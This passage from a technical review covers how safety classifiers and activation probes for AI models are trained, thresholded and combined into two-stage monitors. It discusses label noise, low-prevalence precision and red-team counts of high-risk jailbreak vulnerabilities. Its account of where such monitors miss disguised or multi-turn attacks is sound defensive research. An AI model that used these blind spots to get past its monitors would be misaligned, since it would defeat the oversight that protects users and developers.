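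Developers usually stop training safety classifiers long before the effect of the weighting fades. In their only text experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases. Its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers normally fine-tune such a model for three or four passes. Chu and colleagues trained their guard model for about one.

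In this early phase, weights mostly change the order of learning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare ones from each other by step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay for rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance. A classifier with two labels has only one distinction to learn, so the result applies most directly to classifiers that sort harms into categories.

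Probes fall between simple models and large networks. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models in which only a final linear layer is retrained, which is close to fitting a probe. They looked for the weight that gives both classes the same error rate. For normally distributed features and squared loss, it is

*w* = *r* + (*r* − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where *r* is the ratio of negatives to positives, π is the share of positives, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 20% positives and one feature for every five examples, *r* is 4 but the right weight is 7. Experiments on photographs also favoured larger weights when there were fewer examples for retraining.

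The formula holds only if δ is below 2π, that is, if there are more than half as many positives as features. A probe that reads 5,000 features would need more than 2,500 harmful examples. With fewer, no weight can equalise the two error rates in this model. Few developers of safety classifiers want equal error rates, because benign traffic is so much larger than harmful traffic, but the condition shows how soon weighting reaches its limits when harmful examples are scarce.

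Stromberg and colleagues also found that weighting worked better than undersampling, especially when data were limited. This is compatible with Wang's result, because they kept only as many negatives as positives, and Wang's method of discarding negatives without loss requires keeping many more.

### Six strategies on five safety classifiers

Mishra and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of remedies on safety data. They trained on 29,710 prompt-response pairs and validated on 5,236, with about 3.6% harmful in each set. They report that plain fine-tuning worked poorly under this imbalance, so they tried six strategies on each of five classifiers: standard cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling each raised the harmful share to 20%, which multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by about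 6.5.

For each classifier, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on the validation set, using the F1 score to decide between strategies within 0.02 of each other. They then chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the same set. The table shows the chosen strategies and their results on 6,998 test pairs.

| Classifier | Winning strategy | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
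| DeBERTa-v3, an encoder trained to detect injections | Standard cross-entropy | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Oversampling | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| LAYA, an encoder with a small decision head | Focal loss | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.706 |

Four strategies each performed best in at least one comparison, including leaving the imbalance uncorrected. Undersampling never performed best, perhaps because it left only about 5,500 of the 29,710 pairs for training.

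The paper gives test scores only for each classifier's winning strategy, so the size of its advantage over the others is unknown and may have been small. The validation set had about 190 harmful pairs, and at a recall of 75%, chance would move the measured recall by about three percentage points either way. The uncertainty is larger still because up to seven of the pairs share a prompt. The best of the six strategies could easily differ from one such validation set to another.

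Selecting by recall may also have favoured weighting and resampling. Both raise the classifier's scores, and therefore its recall at any fixed threshold, even if it ranks the pairs no better. Comparing the strategies by AUPRC, or by recall at the same false-positive rate, would have avoided this bias.

The five classifiers are also hard to rank. Four have AUPRCs between 0.646 and 0.706 with overlapping confidence intervals, and Mishra and colleagues decline to rank them. Llama Guard 3 is clearly ahead, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.93, but its weighted loss may not be the reason, because it also differs from the others in architecture and earlier training.

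## What do wrong labels do when harmful examples are rare?

Suppose 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful, and annotators mislabel 1% of the benign exchanges and 10% of the harmful ones. They label 9,990 benign exchanges and 900 harmful ones as harmful, so only about one in twelve of the 10,890 exchanges labeled harmful actually is. If half of the million were harmful, the same error rates would make about 99% of the "harmful" labels correct.

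Benign exchanges wrongly labelled harmful cause nearly all of the damage. Suppose a developer estimates how much a feature differs between harmful and benign exchanges by comparing its average in the two labelled groups. The benign exchanges in the "harmful" group shrink the measured difference about twelvefold. If the feature is only a weak sign of harm, the estimate is as uncertain as one based on 73 correctly labelled harmful exchanges instead of 1,000. Correcting the labels of the 100 missed harmful exchanges would raise that equivalent number only to about 90, while correcting the 9,990 wrong "harmful" labels would raise it to about 900.

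### What the loss learns from noisy labels

In this example, the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the exchange is truly harmful. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, call this class-conditional noise. Let *h* be the true probability that a text is harmful, ρ₀ the share of benign texts that annotators label harmful, and ρ₁ the share of harmful texts that they label benign. A text gets the label "harmful" if it is harmful and the annotator is right, or if it is benign and the annotator is wrong. The probability of that label is therefore

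*q* = (1 − ρ₁)*h* + ρ₀(1 − *h*) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)*h*

Training with binary cross-entropy moves the score towards *q*, because *q* is the frequency of the label in the training data. In the example, *q* = 0.01 + 0.89*h*, so *q* rises linearly with *h*.

| True probability of harm | Score with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 |
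| 1 | 0.900 |

If ρ₀ and ρ₁ add up to less than 1, the scores still rise with the true probability of harm, so the ranking of exchanges doesn't change. But the scores are no longer calibrated, since they average 1.1% although only 0.1% of the exchanges are harmful.

Wrong labels also change the right threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.1% when the labels are correct, but 1.09% for these scores. Keeping it at 0.1% would flag all one million exchanges, because even a certainly harmless text scores 1%.

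Noise also makes it harder to learn which texts lie above that threshold. Suppose 0.1% of texts of one kind are harmful. With correct labels, a developer needs about 3,000 of these texts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful example. With the noisy labels, the developer has to distinguish a 1.09% frequency of harmful labels from a 1.00% frequency, which takes about 50,000 texts of that kind.

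Published results on label noise often sound more reassuring because they measure accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5. In this example, a noisy score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.55, so few decisions would change at that cut-off. Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network on artificial data after flipping 20% of the labels. Its accuracy on clean test data was 98.4%, against 99.2% for a network trained on correct labels, but its predicted probabilities were much less certain.

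### Errors that gather on hard cases

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that annotators are more likely to mislabel harder and more ambiguous examples. Label noise is called instance-dependent when the error rate varies from text to text. The relabelling study by Ferrao and colleagues suggests that safety data have this problem. Of the prompts that were hard for their small classifiers, 70.1% were adversarial, and the new labels differed from the old ones more often on adversarial prompts than on others.

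*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that the formula for *q* still holds when ρ₀ and ρ₁ differ between texts. Suppose that 90% of prompts with a certain disguise are harmful, and annotators miss 70% of the harmful ones. About 27% of these prompts get the label "harmful". Suppose also that only 5% of a certain kind of alarming-sounding question are harmful, but annotators label 40% of the benign ones harmful. About 43% of these questions get the label. A classifier trained on unlimited data with these labels would rank the mostly benign questions above the mostly harmful prompts, and no threshold could correct that ranking.

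Menon and colleagues prove that wrong labels don't change the ranking if, roughly, errors are most common where the true probability is near 0.5 and become rarer towards 0 and 1. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation. It fits texts that would make a well-informed reader hesitate, but it fits disguised attacks poorly, because most annotators miss the trick even though the correct label may be obvious to anyone who notices it.

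Even if annotators are equally likely to err in either direction on a given text, a single threshold works only at 0.5. Let *f* be the probability of a wrong label for a text. Menon and colleagues show that a true probability above *t* corresponds to a noisy probability above

*t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*)

At *t* = 0.5 the second term is zero. At *t* = 0.001, the right threshold is about 0.011 for texts that annotators mislabel 1% of the time and about 0.051 for texts they mislabel 5% of the time. To set the threshold correctly, a developer would need to know the error rate for each kind of text.

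Wrong labels can also cause errors in other labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on WildGuardTrain's safety labels, which were left unchanged. GPT-4.1 added a harm category and a jailbreak strategy to the texts labelled unsafe, and all other texts automatically got the label "benign" for both. A disguised attack that the original labelling missed therefore has the wrong harm category and jailbreak strategy too.

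### Confident contradictions and memorised errors

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a wrong label adds the most loss when the classifier is confident and right. Suppose a classifier scores every benign exchange in the example 0.001 and every harmful one 0.999. The mislabelled exchanges make up 1% of the data but account for 99% of its loss. A benign exchange labelled harmful pushes its logit up as hard as 999 correctly labelled benign exchanges together push theirs down. The classifier would lower its average loss from 0.071 to 0.056 by becoming less confident, scoring benign exchanges 0.01 and harmful ones 0.9.

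Some losses are far more sensitive to wrong labels than binary cross-entropy. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, notes that binary cross-entropy, also called the logistic loss, grows only about linearly as the classifier becomes more confident against the label. The exponential loss used by AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers, grows exponentially. At a logit of −7, an example labeled "harmful" has a loss of 7 under cross-entropy and about 1,100 under the exponential loss.

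A large network can also lower the loss by memorising the wrong labels. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, recall earlier experiments in which image networks fitted completely random labels. A safety classifier that memorises a news report mislabelled as harmful may flag similar reports, and one that memorises an attack mislabelled as safe may let similar attacks through.

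Early stopping can limit this, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. But networks also learn rare classes late, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis found with images of digits. If a training set has five correctly labelled examples of an unusual attack, they may look much like five annotation errors, and training that stops early enough to avoid memorising the errors may also stop before the network learns the attack.

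### Correcting the loss for known noise rates

If a developer knows both error rates, Natarajan and colleagues show how to build a loss whose average under noisy labels equals the ordinary loss under correct ones. Write *L*₁ = −ln *p* for the loss with a harmful label and *L*₀ = −ln(1 − *p*) for the loss with a benign one. The corrected losses are

labelled harmful: [(1 − ρ₀)*L*₁ − ρ₁*L*₀] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

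labelled benign: [(1 − ρ₁)*L*₀ − ρ₀*L*₁] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

In the example, a truly benign exchange gets the loss (0.90*L*₀ − 0.01*L*₁) / 0.89 with probability 0.99 and the loss (0.99*L*₁ − 0.10*L*₀) / 0.89 with probability 0.01. The *L*₁ terms cancel in the average, which leaves exactly *L*₀.

The subtraction is risky with a flexible network. If the network memorises a "harmful" label and its score approaches 1, *L*₀ grows without limit, so the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity. Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee depends on the model's flexibility and weakens as the noise rates rise.

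A simpler alternative is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then solve the straight-line formula for the true probability:

*h* = (*q* − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Both methods need precise estimates of the noise rates when the threshold is low. Suppose the developer believes that annotators mislabel 1% of benign exchanges, but the true figure is 1.1%. A text that is certainly harmless then scores 0.011, which the formula converts to a 0.11% probability of harm, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.1% would flag every exchange. If the true figure is 0.9%, the classifier would flag only texts whose probability of harm is at least about 0.21%, twice the intended limit. Measuring a 1% error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would require checking about 38,000 benign exchanges, and the checkers would have to make almost no mistakes.

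Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the noise rates by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping those that do best on held-out data. They also propose a method that minimizes total errors by changing only the weights on the two labels. In the example, it would weight harmful labels only 1.2 times as heavily as benign ones. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. That is impressive for balanced problems, but it doesn't measure how well the methods find a threshold at 0.1%.

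### Losses that need no noise rates

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, found a condition under which a loss tolerates noise without any correction. The loss for a harmful label and the loss for a benign one must add up to the same constant *C* at every score. If annotators flip each label with probability ρ, the expected loss on a text is

(1 − ρ)*L* + ρ(*C* − *L*) = ρ*C* + (1 − 2ρ)*L*

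where *L* is the loss with the correct label. As long as ρ is below one half, the classifier that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one. Cross-entropy fails the condition, because its two losses add up to 1.39 at a score of 0.5 and 4.62 at a score of 0.01.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to several classes and recommended the mean absolute error. With two labels, this is equivalent to 1 minus the probability given to the correct label. When the two error rates differ, their guarantee requires a classifier with zero loss on correct labels, a condition they call restrictive.

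The mean absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. A score of 0 minimizes the expected loss whether a text has a 0.01%, 2% or 40% chance of harm, so a developer cannot place a threshold at 0.1%. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) confirm in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that symmetric losses in general cannot recover probabilities. Olmin and Lindsten found that networks trained with such losses can still overfit wrong labels.

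A more basic problem for rare harms is that the mean absolute error resists noise by reducing the influence of labels that contradict a confident classifier, whether or not those labels are correct. If a text labeled harmful is scored 0.01, the gradient on the logit has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.0099 under the mean absolute error. This protects the classifier when the label is wrong, but it equally weakens a correct label on an unfamiliar attack, which may be the example the classifier most needs to learn from.

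Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that symmetric losses are more useful for learning to rank. Their objective compares the scores of pairs of texts, one labelled harmful and one labelled benign. Let *a* be the share of truly harmful texts among those labelled harmful, and *b* the share among those labelled benign. With a symmetric loss, the objective on noisy labels equals (*a* − *b*) times the objective on clean labels, plus a constant. The same ranking is therefore best for both, and the developer doesn't need to know the noise rates. In the running example, *a* − *b* is 0.083, so the signal is a twelfth as strong as it would be with clean labels. The result also assumes class-conditional noise, and the developer still needs well-labelled data to choose a threshold.

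Lemire Paquin and colleagues showed in 2026 that any loss can be split into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all possible labels. For binary cross-entropy with logit *z*, this is the unhinged loss, which equals −*z*/2 for a harmful label and *z*/2 for a benign one. Because both are straight lines, the gradient with respect to the logit is the same size for every example, whatever its score. Correctly classified texts therefore keep their influence on training and can outweigh errors. If fewer than half of some indistinguishable texts are labelled harmful, training lowers their logit without limit, so the scores again don't give probabilities.

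Their new losses, which combine the unhinged loss with the mean absolute error, performed competitively on image benchmarks with noisy labels. The 2017 study by Ghosh and colleagues used images, news topics and film reviews. Neither study used safety data, which would be a harder test because positives are rare and attacks can be disguised.

### Does noise defeat cross-entropy altogether?

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. A well-known theorem about convex losses seems to rule it out for noisy data. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that for any loss in a broad convex family and any noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that is easy to learn from correct labels but leads to 50% errors when labels are randomly flipped. Early stopping does not prevent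 this.

Their dataset has four items, all positive, described by two features. One item is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ), and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets all four right. If γ is 0.02 and annotators flip 10% of the labels, each item should score 0.9. But the logistic regression with the lowest loss gives the items scores of 0.92, 0.73, 0.47 and 0.47, so the last two fall below 0.5. To give those two a score of 0.9 using only the first feature, the classifier would need a logit of 110 on the first item, and the loss would be very large whenever that item's label was flipped.

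The theorem applies to classifiers that add up fixed features with learned weights. Long and Servedio note that a more flexible model could avoid the failure by giving every item the same low confidence. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the linear model rather than the loss. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), collects papers that cite the theorem as if it showed that convex losses in general cannot handle noise. For safety classifiers, the theorem means that simple noise may destroy even a linear probe's ranking of examples. It doesn't show that an encoder or a guard model trained with cross-entropy must fail.

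### Fixing the labels

Most of the evidence from safety data concerns relabelling and filtering. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searched 11 safety datasets for wrong labels by comparing each text's label with those of the most similar texts. The estimated error rate averaged 6.16% and ranged from 2.2% for obscenity labels in a collection of online comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. People did not check all of the detected errors. One detected error, from BeaverTails, is an answer labelled unsafe that only told the user they "cannot legally hack Amazon".

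Zhu and colleagues' method for correcting labels improved the performance of classifiers built on the language models BERT and GPT-2. It also reduced the human effort needed to find missed toxic comments by about 90%. But the method assumes that similar texts have the same correct label. Hard negatives and disguised attacks violate this assumption, so the method is weakest where instance-dependent errors are most common.

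Other methods look for examples where a trained model contradicts the label. Confident learning treats a label as wrong if a model trained on separate data confidently predicts another class (*Data filtering methods for training language models*, 2026). The developers of the safety classifier described in *Shieldstral* (2026) used cross-validation to filter public datasets. The Qwen Team split the data for Qwen3Guard in two, then trained a strict and a lenient model on each half to relabel the other half. This let the team mark borderline items as "controversial".

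Like robust losses, these filters can treat correct labels on rare harms as errors. If a rare attack has only a few examples in one half of the data, a model trained on that half may confidently classify the examples in the other half as benign. The filter would then delete or relabel correctly labeled examples. Developers can reduce this risk by having people review examples labeled "harmful" that the model classifies as benign, instead of deleting or relabeling them automatically.

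When harm is rare, the "harmful" labels are the sensible ones to recheck first. In the running example, a second annotator would read only 10,890 of the million exchanges. If the second annotator has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, keeping only the exchanges that both label harmful leaves about 100 benign exchanges and 810 harmful ones. This raises the share of correct "harmful" labels from 8% to 89%. If the second annotator repeats half of the first one's mistakes on benign exchanges, the share rises only to 14%. Independent judgement therefore matters more than the number of checks, and a clearer policy or more information may help more than another check. When Ferrao and colleagues added human descriptions of the user's intent to their new labels, the F1 score rose further, from 0.811 to 0.822.

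Soft labels don't remove this kind of noise. If each annotator mislabels 1% of harmless texts, the average soft label of a harmless text is still 0.01, and the straight-line formula is unchanged. Adding more votes reduces the variance of the training target but not its bias. A majority vote of three independent annotators would lower the 0.01 to about 0.0003, but it would also hide real disagreement. Wróbel and colleagues trained their Polish safety classifiers on soft labels, which suit harms that people disagree about but cannot correct a mistake that most annotators share.

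### Wrong labels in the test set

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a classifier's true error rate from its rate of disagreement with the test labels. When some of those labels are wrong, a test measures the disagreement rate.

If the million exchanges were a test set, a perfect classifier would disagree with 10,090 labels, namely the 9,990 benign exchanges labelled harmful and the 100 harmful ones labelled benign. Its measured recall would be only 8%. A classifier that never flagged anything would disagree with 10,890, so it would look almost as accurate.

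Wrong labels in a test set can change which classifier appears better. *Data filtering methods for training language models* cites an audit of ten popular datasets, which found that an average of 3.4% of test labels were wrong and that correcting them changed the rankings of models. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) argues that errors in test labels do at least as much damage as errors in training labels.

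False-positive rates are especially vulnerable, because developers often measure them on ordinary traffic that they assume to be benign. Suppose such a test set has 100,000 items, of which 0.5% are really harmful. The measured rate is then

0.995 × false-positive rate + 0.005 × recall

A classifier with an actual false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90% would have a measured false-positive rate of 0.55%. A worse classifier, with an actual rate of 0.2% and a recall of 40%, would look better, with a measured rate of 0.40%. A perfect classifier would have a measured rate of 0.5%.

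If the developer now raises the threshold until the measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, the classifier can flag at most 100 of the 100,000 items. It must then miss at least 400 of the 500 harmful ones, so its recall on them is at most 20%.

Contamination below 0.5% can still matter. Chu and colleagues found that about 0.2% of the prompts in their public chat logs were unsafe, which is twice the target rate of 0.1%.

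Reading the flagged items by hand solves most of this problem. For the classifier with 90% recall, a reviewer would read about 550 items and find that about 100 are benign, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. If the reviewer mistook 5% of the 450 harmful items for benign ones, the estimate would rise only to 0.12%. The 50 harmful items the classifier missed are much harder to find because they are among the 99,450 items it did not flag.

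## How often is an alarm right, and where should the threshold be?

Even with perfect labels, a classifier that rarely flags harmless exchanges can raise mostly false alarms, because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm, and developers have made different choices about this.

### Precision at low prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Of all exchanges, a share π*R* is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*F* is benign and flagged. Precision is therefore

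precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign exchanges, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.9%. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 benign exchanges, so 95 of its roughly 595 alarms are right, or about one in six.

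Written as odds, the formula separates the stream from the classifier:

odds that an alarm is right = π / (1 − π) × *R* / *F*

Halving the false-positive rate doubles the odds that an alarm is right, whereas raising recall from 95% to 100% improves them by only 5%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence, which here means flagging one benign exchange in 10,000.

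The table gives the precision of a classifier with 95% recall in four different streams.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 49% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 66% | 16% | 1.9% |

A precision of one in six may be fine if an alarm only sends the exchange to a reviewer, who would read 595 exchanges out of a million. It would be too low for banning users automatically, since about five harmless exchanges would lead to a ban for every harmful one.

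Several alarms from one user are stronger evidence than a single alarm. If each harmless prompt had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless user who sent 100 prompts would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of triggering five or more. The true chance is much higher because false alarms cluster. A virology student, for example, asks many questions that resemble dangerous ones. Still, Cunningham and colleagues used repeated refusals to separate real attack attempts from other use of their test accounts, counting only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused.

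### Why common measures hide the problem

Here is the same classifier at two false-positive rates, judged by several measures.

| Measure | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the stream | 99.00% | 99.95% |
| F1 score on a balanced test set | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| F1 score in the stream | 0.019 | 0.27 |
| Precision in the stream | 0.9% | 16% |

Accuracy is again uninformative, since a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. The twentyfold cut in false alarms hardly changes the F1 score on a balanced test set, because when half the items are harmful, even a 1% false-positive rate produces few false alarms compared with correct ones. In the stream, the same cut raises the F1 score about fifteenfold.

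The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) has a similar weakness. Even at an AUROC of 0.99, a random benign item outscores a random harmful one 1% of the time. In the stream of a million exchanges, the average harmful one would therefore rank below about 10,000 benign ones.

Two classifiers can also have nearly the same AUROC when only one of them is useful at low false-positive rates. Suppose their ROC curves coincide at false-positive rates above 1%, but below 1% the first classifier catches 95% of the harm and the second catches none. Their AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, although only the first would be useful at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

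Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate avoids these problems because it measures how much harm a classifier catches at a level of disruption the operator can accept. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they set each of their probes and classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measured how many attacks got past each one.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a lot of benign data. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05% will flag an average of five in 10,000 benign items, but the count in a single test could easily be two or nine by chance. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 200,000 benign items. If a test on 3,000 benign items produces no false alarms, it shows only that the rate is unlikely to be above 0.1%.

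### The loss averages, but the threshold sits at the extreme

Binary cross-entropy averages the loss over all training examples. A classifier's performance at a false-positive rate of 0.05% depends on how it scores the most suspicious-looking 0.05% of benign items (1 in 2,000), which have little influence on that average.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 benign examples. The classifier scores 9,995 of them 0.05 and the other five 0.9, and the threshold is 0.8. Lowering the 9,995 scores to 0.04 would cut the total loss by about 105 without changing any decisions. Lowering the other five scores to 0.04 would remove every false alarm but cut the loss by only about 11. The loss gradient with respect to the logit is 18 times as large for each of the five as for each of the 9,995, but there are about 2,000 times as many examples in the larger group.

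A flexible enough classifier with unlimited data could score every text at its true probability, so there would be no conflict. In practice, a classifier with limited capacity may use it to fit the bulk of the data. It also has only five examples from which to learn what the most misleading benign texts look like.

Developers can compensate by choosing among trained classifiers according to their errors at the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data. This lowered the error on test data by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. The version that did best on validation data was often not the best on test data, which came from different kinds of prompts. Changing the probe's design reduced the error far more, from a typical 6.4% for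 the plain averaging probe to 2.5% for the best design.

### How developers set thresholds

Setting a threshold by the harm each kind of error causes, as described earlier, requires calibrated scores and an estimate of those harms. Developers often lack both, so they set thresholds by counting errors on test data.

Anthropic's researchers fixed the flag rate at a limit of 0.1% on WildChat, which in effect limited how often each classifier could interrupt ordinary users. This method requires no harmful examples and no estimate of prevalence, and any improvement in the classifier shows up as higher recall for the same amount of disruption. But the limit does not depend on how bad a miss would be, so the threshold would be the same for mild insults as for nerve agents. The flag rate also limits precision. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier flags 0.1% of traffic, at most one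 alarm in ten can be right.

A flag rate set on one collection of chats also only roughly matches the rate on production traffic. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' systems had the same limit but refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues let the two kinds of error trade off against each other. They chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. Their reasons were that attacks are very rare and that a classifier should almost never block an ordinary prompt, whereas blocking an occasional harmless question about hacking is acceptable. The validation data contained no hard negatives, so in practice the threshold minimised

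(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Under this rule, raising the threshold to cut the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile as long as recall falls by less than one percentage point. Because the weights apply to rates, how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm depends on how common attacks are in the stream. With this tenfold weight on false positives, a miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as much if one in a million is.

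The team had first given misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. The table shows how their preferred probe design, which takes the highest weighted average over ten tokens, performed under each weighting. They also chose the starting point by weighted error, so the two columns may come from different trained probes.

| Error on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
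| Benign long prompts flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

The researchers changed the weight once, because the first weighting led to extremely high miss rates. They therefore chose the final values partly by looking at the results, which is a sensible way to find out what one is willing to accept, but means the weights are not an independent estimate of harm. They also tried a hard limit on the false-positive rate and found it confusing, because a tiny change in a probe could push it over the limit and make its result jump.

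Most alarms would be wrong under either weighting if attacks were rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, about one alarm in 26 would be right under the first weighting and about one in 78 under the second. With so many false alarms, a company could hardly refuse every flagged prompt, but it could check those prompts again.

When a flag leads only to another check, a developer can instead start by choosing the recall it wants. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of one system low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and accepted the resulting false alarms.

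### Two-stage systems

A two-stage system runs a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first finds suspicious. In the production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

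*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 2 and the larger classifier's is −6, the combined logit is −1.6, a score of 0.17, so a low logit from the larger classifier can outweigh a high one from the probe.

The earlier rates, 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% flagged for refusal, come from a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalated and 500 flagged for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges is flagged for refusal.

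Suppose again that 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and that the probe escalates 98 of them. About one in 560 escalated exchanges is harmful, 18 times the original prevalence. If the second stage then refuses 97% of those 98 harmful exchanges and 0.74% of the escalated benign ones, the system refuses 95 harmful and about 405 benign exchanges. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.04%, far below that of either stage alone. The second stage has the harder task, because the probe has already flagged the benign exchanges it receives as suspicious.

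Using a probe for the first stage also saves a lot of computation. In an earlier version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much computation per input as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second model on all traffic, the first stage used 33% as much computation and the second stage 10%, so screening accounted for 77% of the total. Replacing the screening model with a probe, which uses almost no computation, reduced the system's total by a factor of about eight.

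In this design, the second stage cannot catch a harmful exchange that the first stage passes. It can also reject correct alarms, as happened with the monitor for Anthropic's coding agent. It helps if the two stages make different mistakes. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, scores on attacks agreed less closely between the probe and a fine-tuned classifier than between two fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

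Other developers divide the work differently. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds, so that it passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's cost. Sending more raised the error, although the confidence intervals are wide. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier identifies a conversation's topic, such as biology, and its second tier judges harm. SC Media reports that Anthropic still combines an activation screen with a second classifier in the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026.

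### Refusal rates and red-teaming results

We can learn little about the new design by comparing its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, because the traffic, thresholds and underlying models may all have changed. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

The table shows four systems from the paper. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Costs are relative to the older system.

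| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage, both language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

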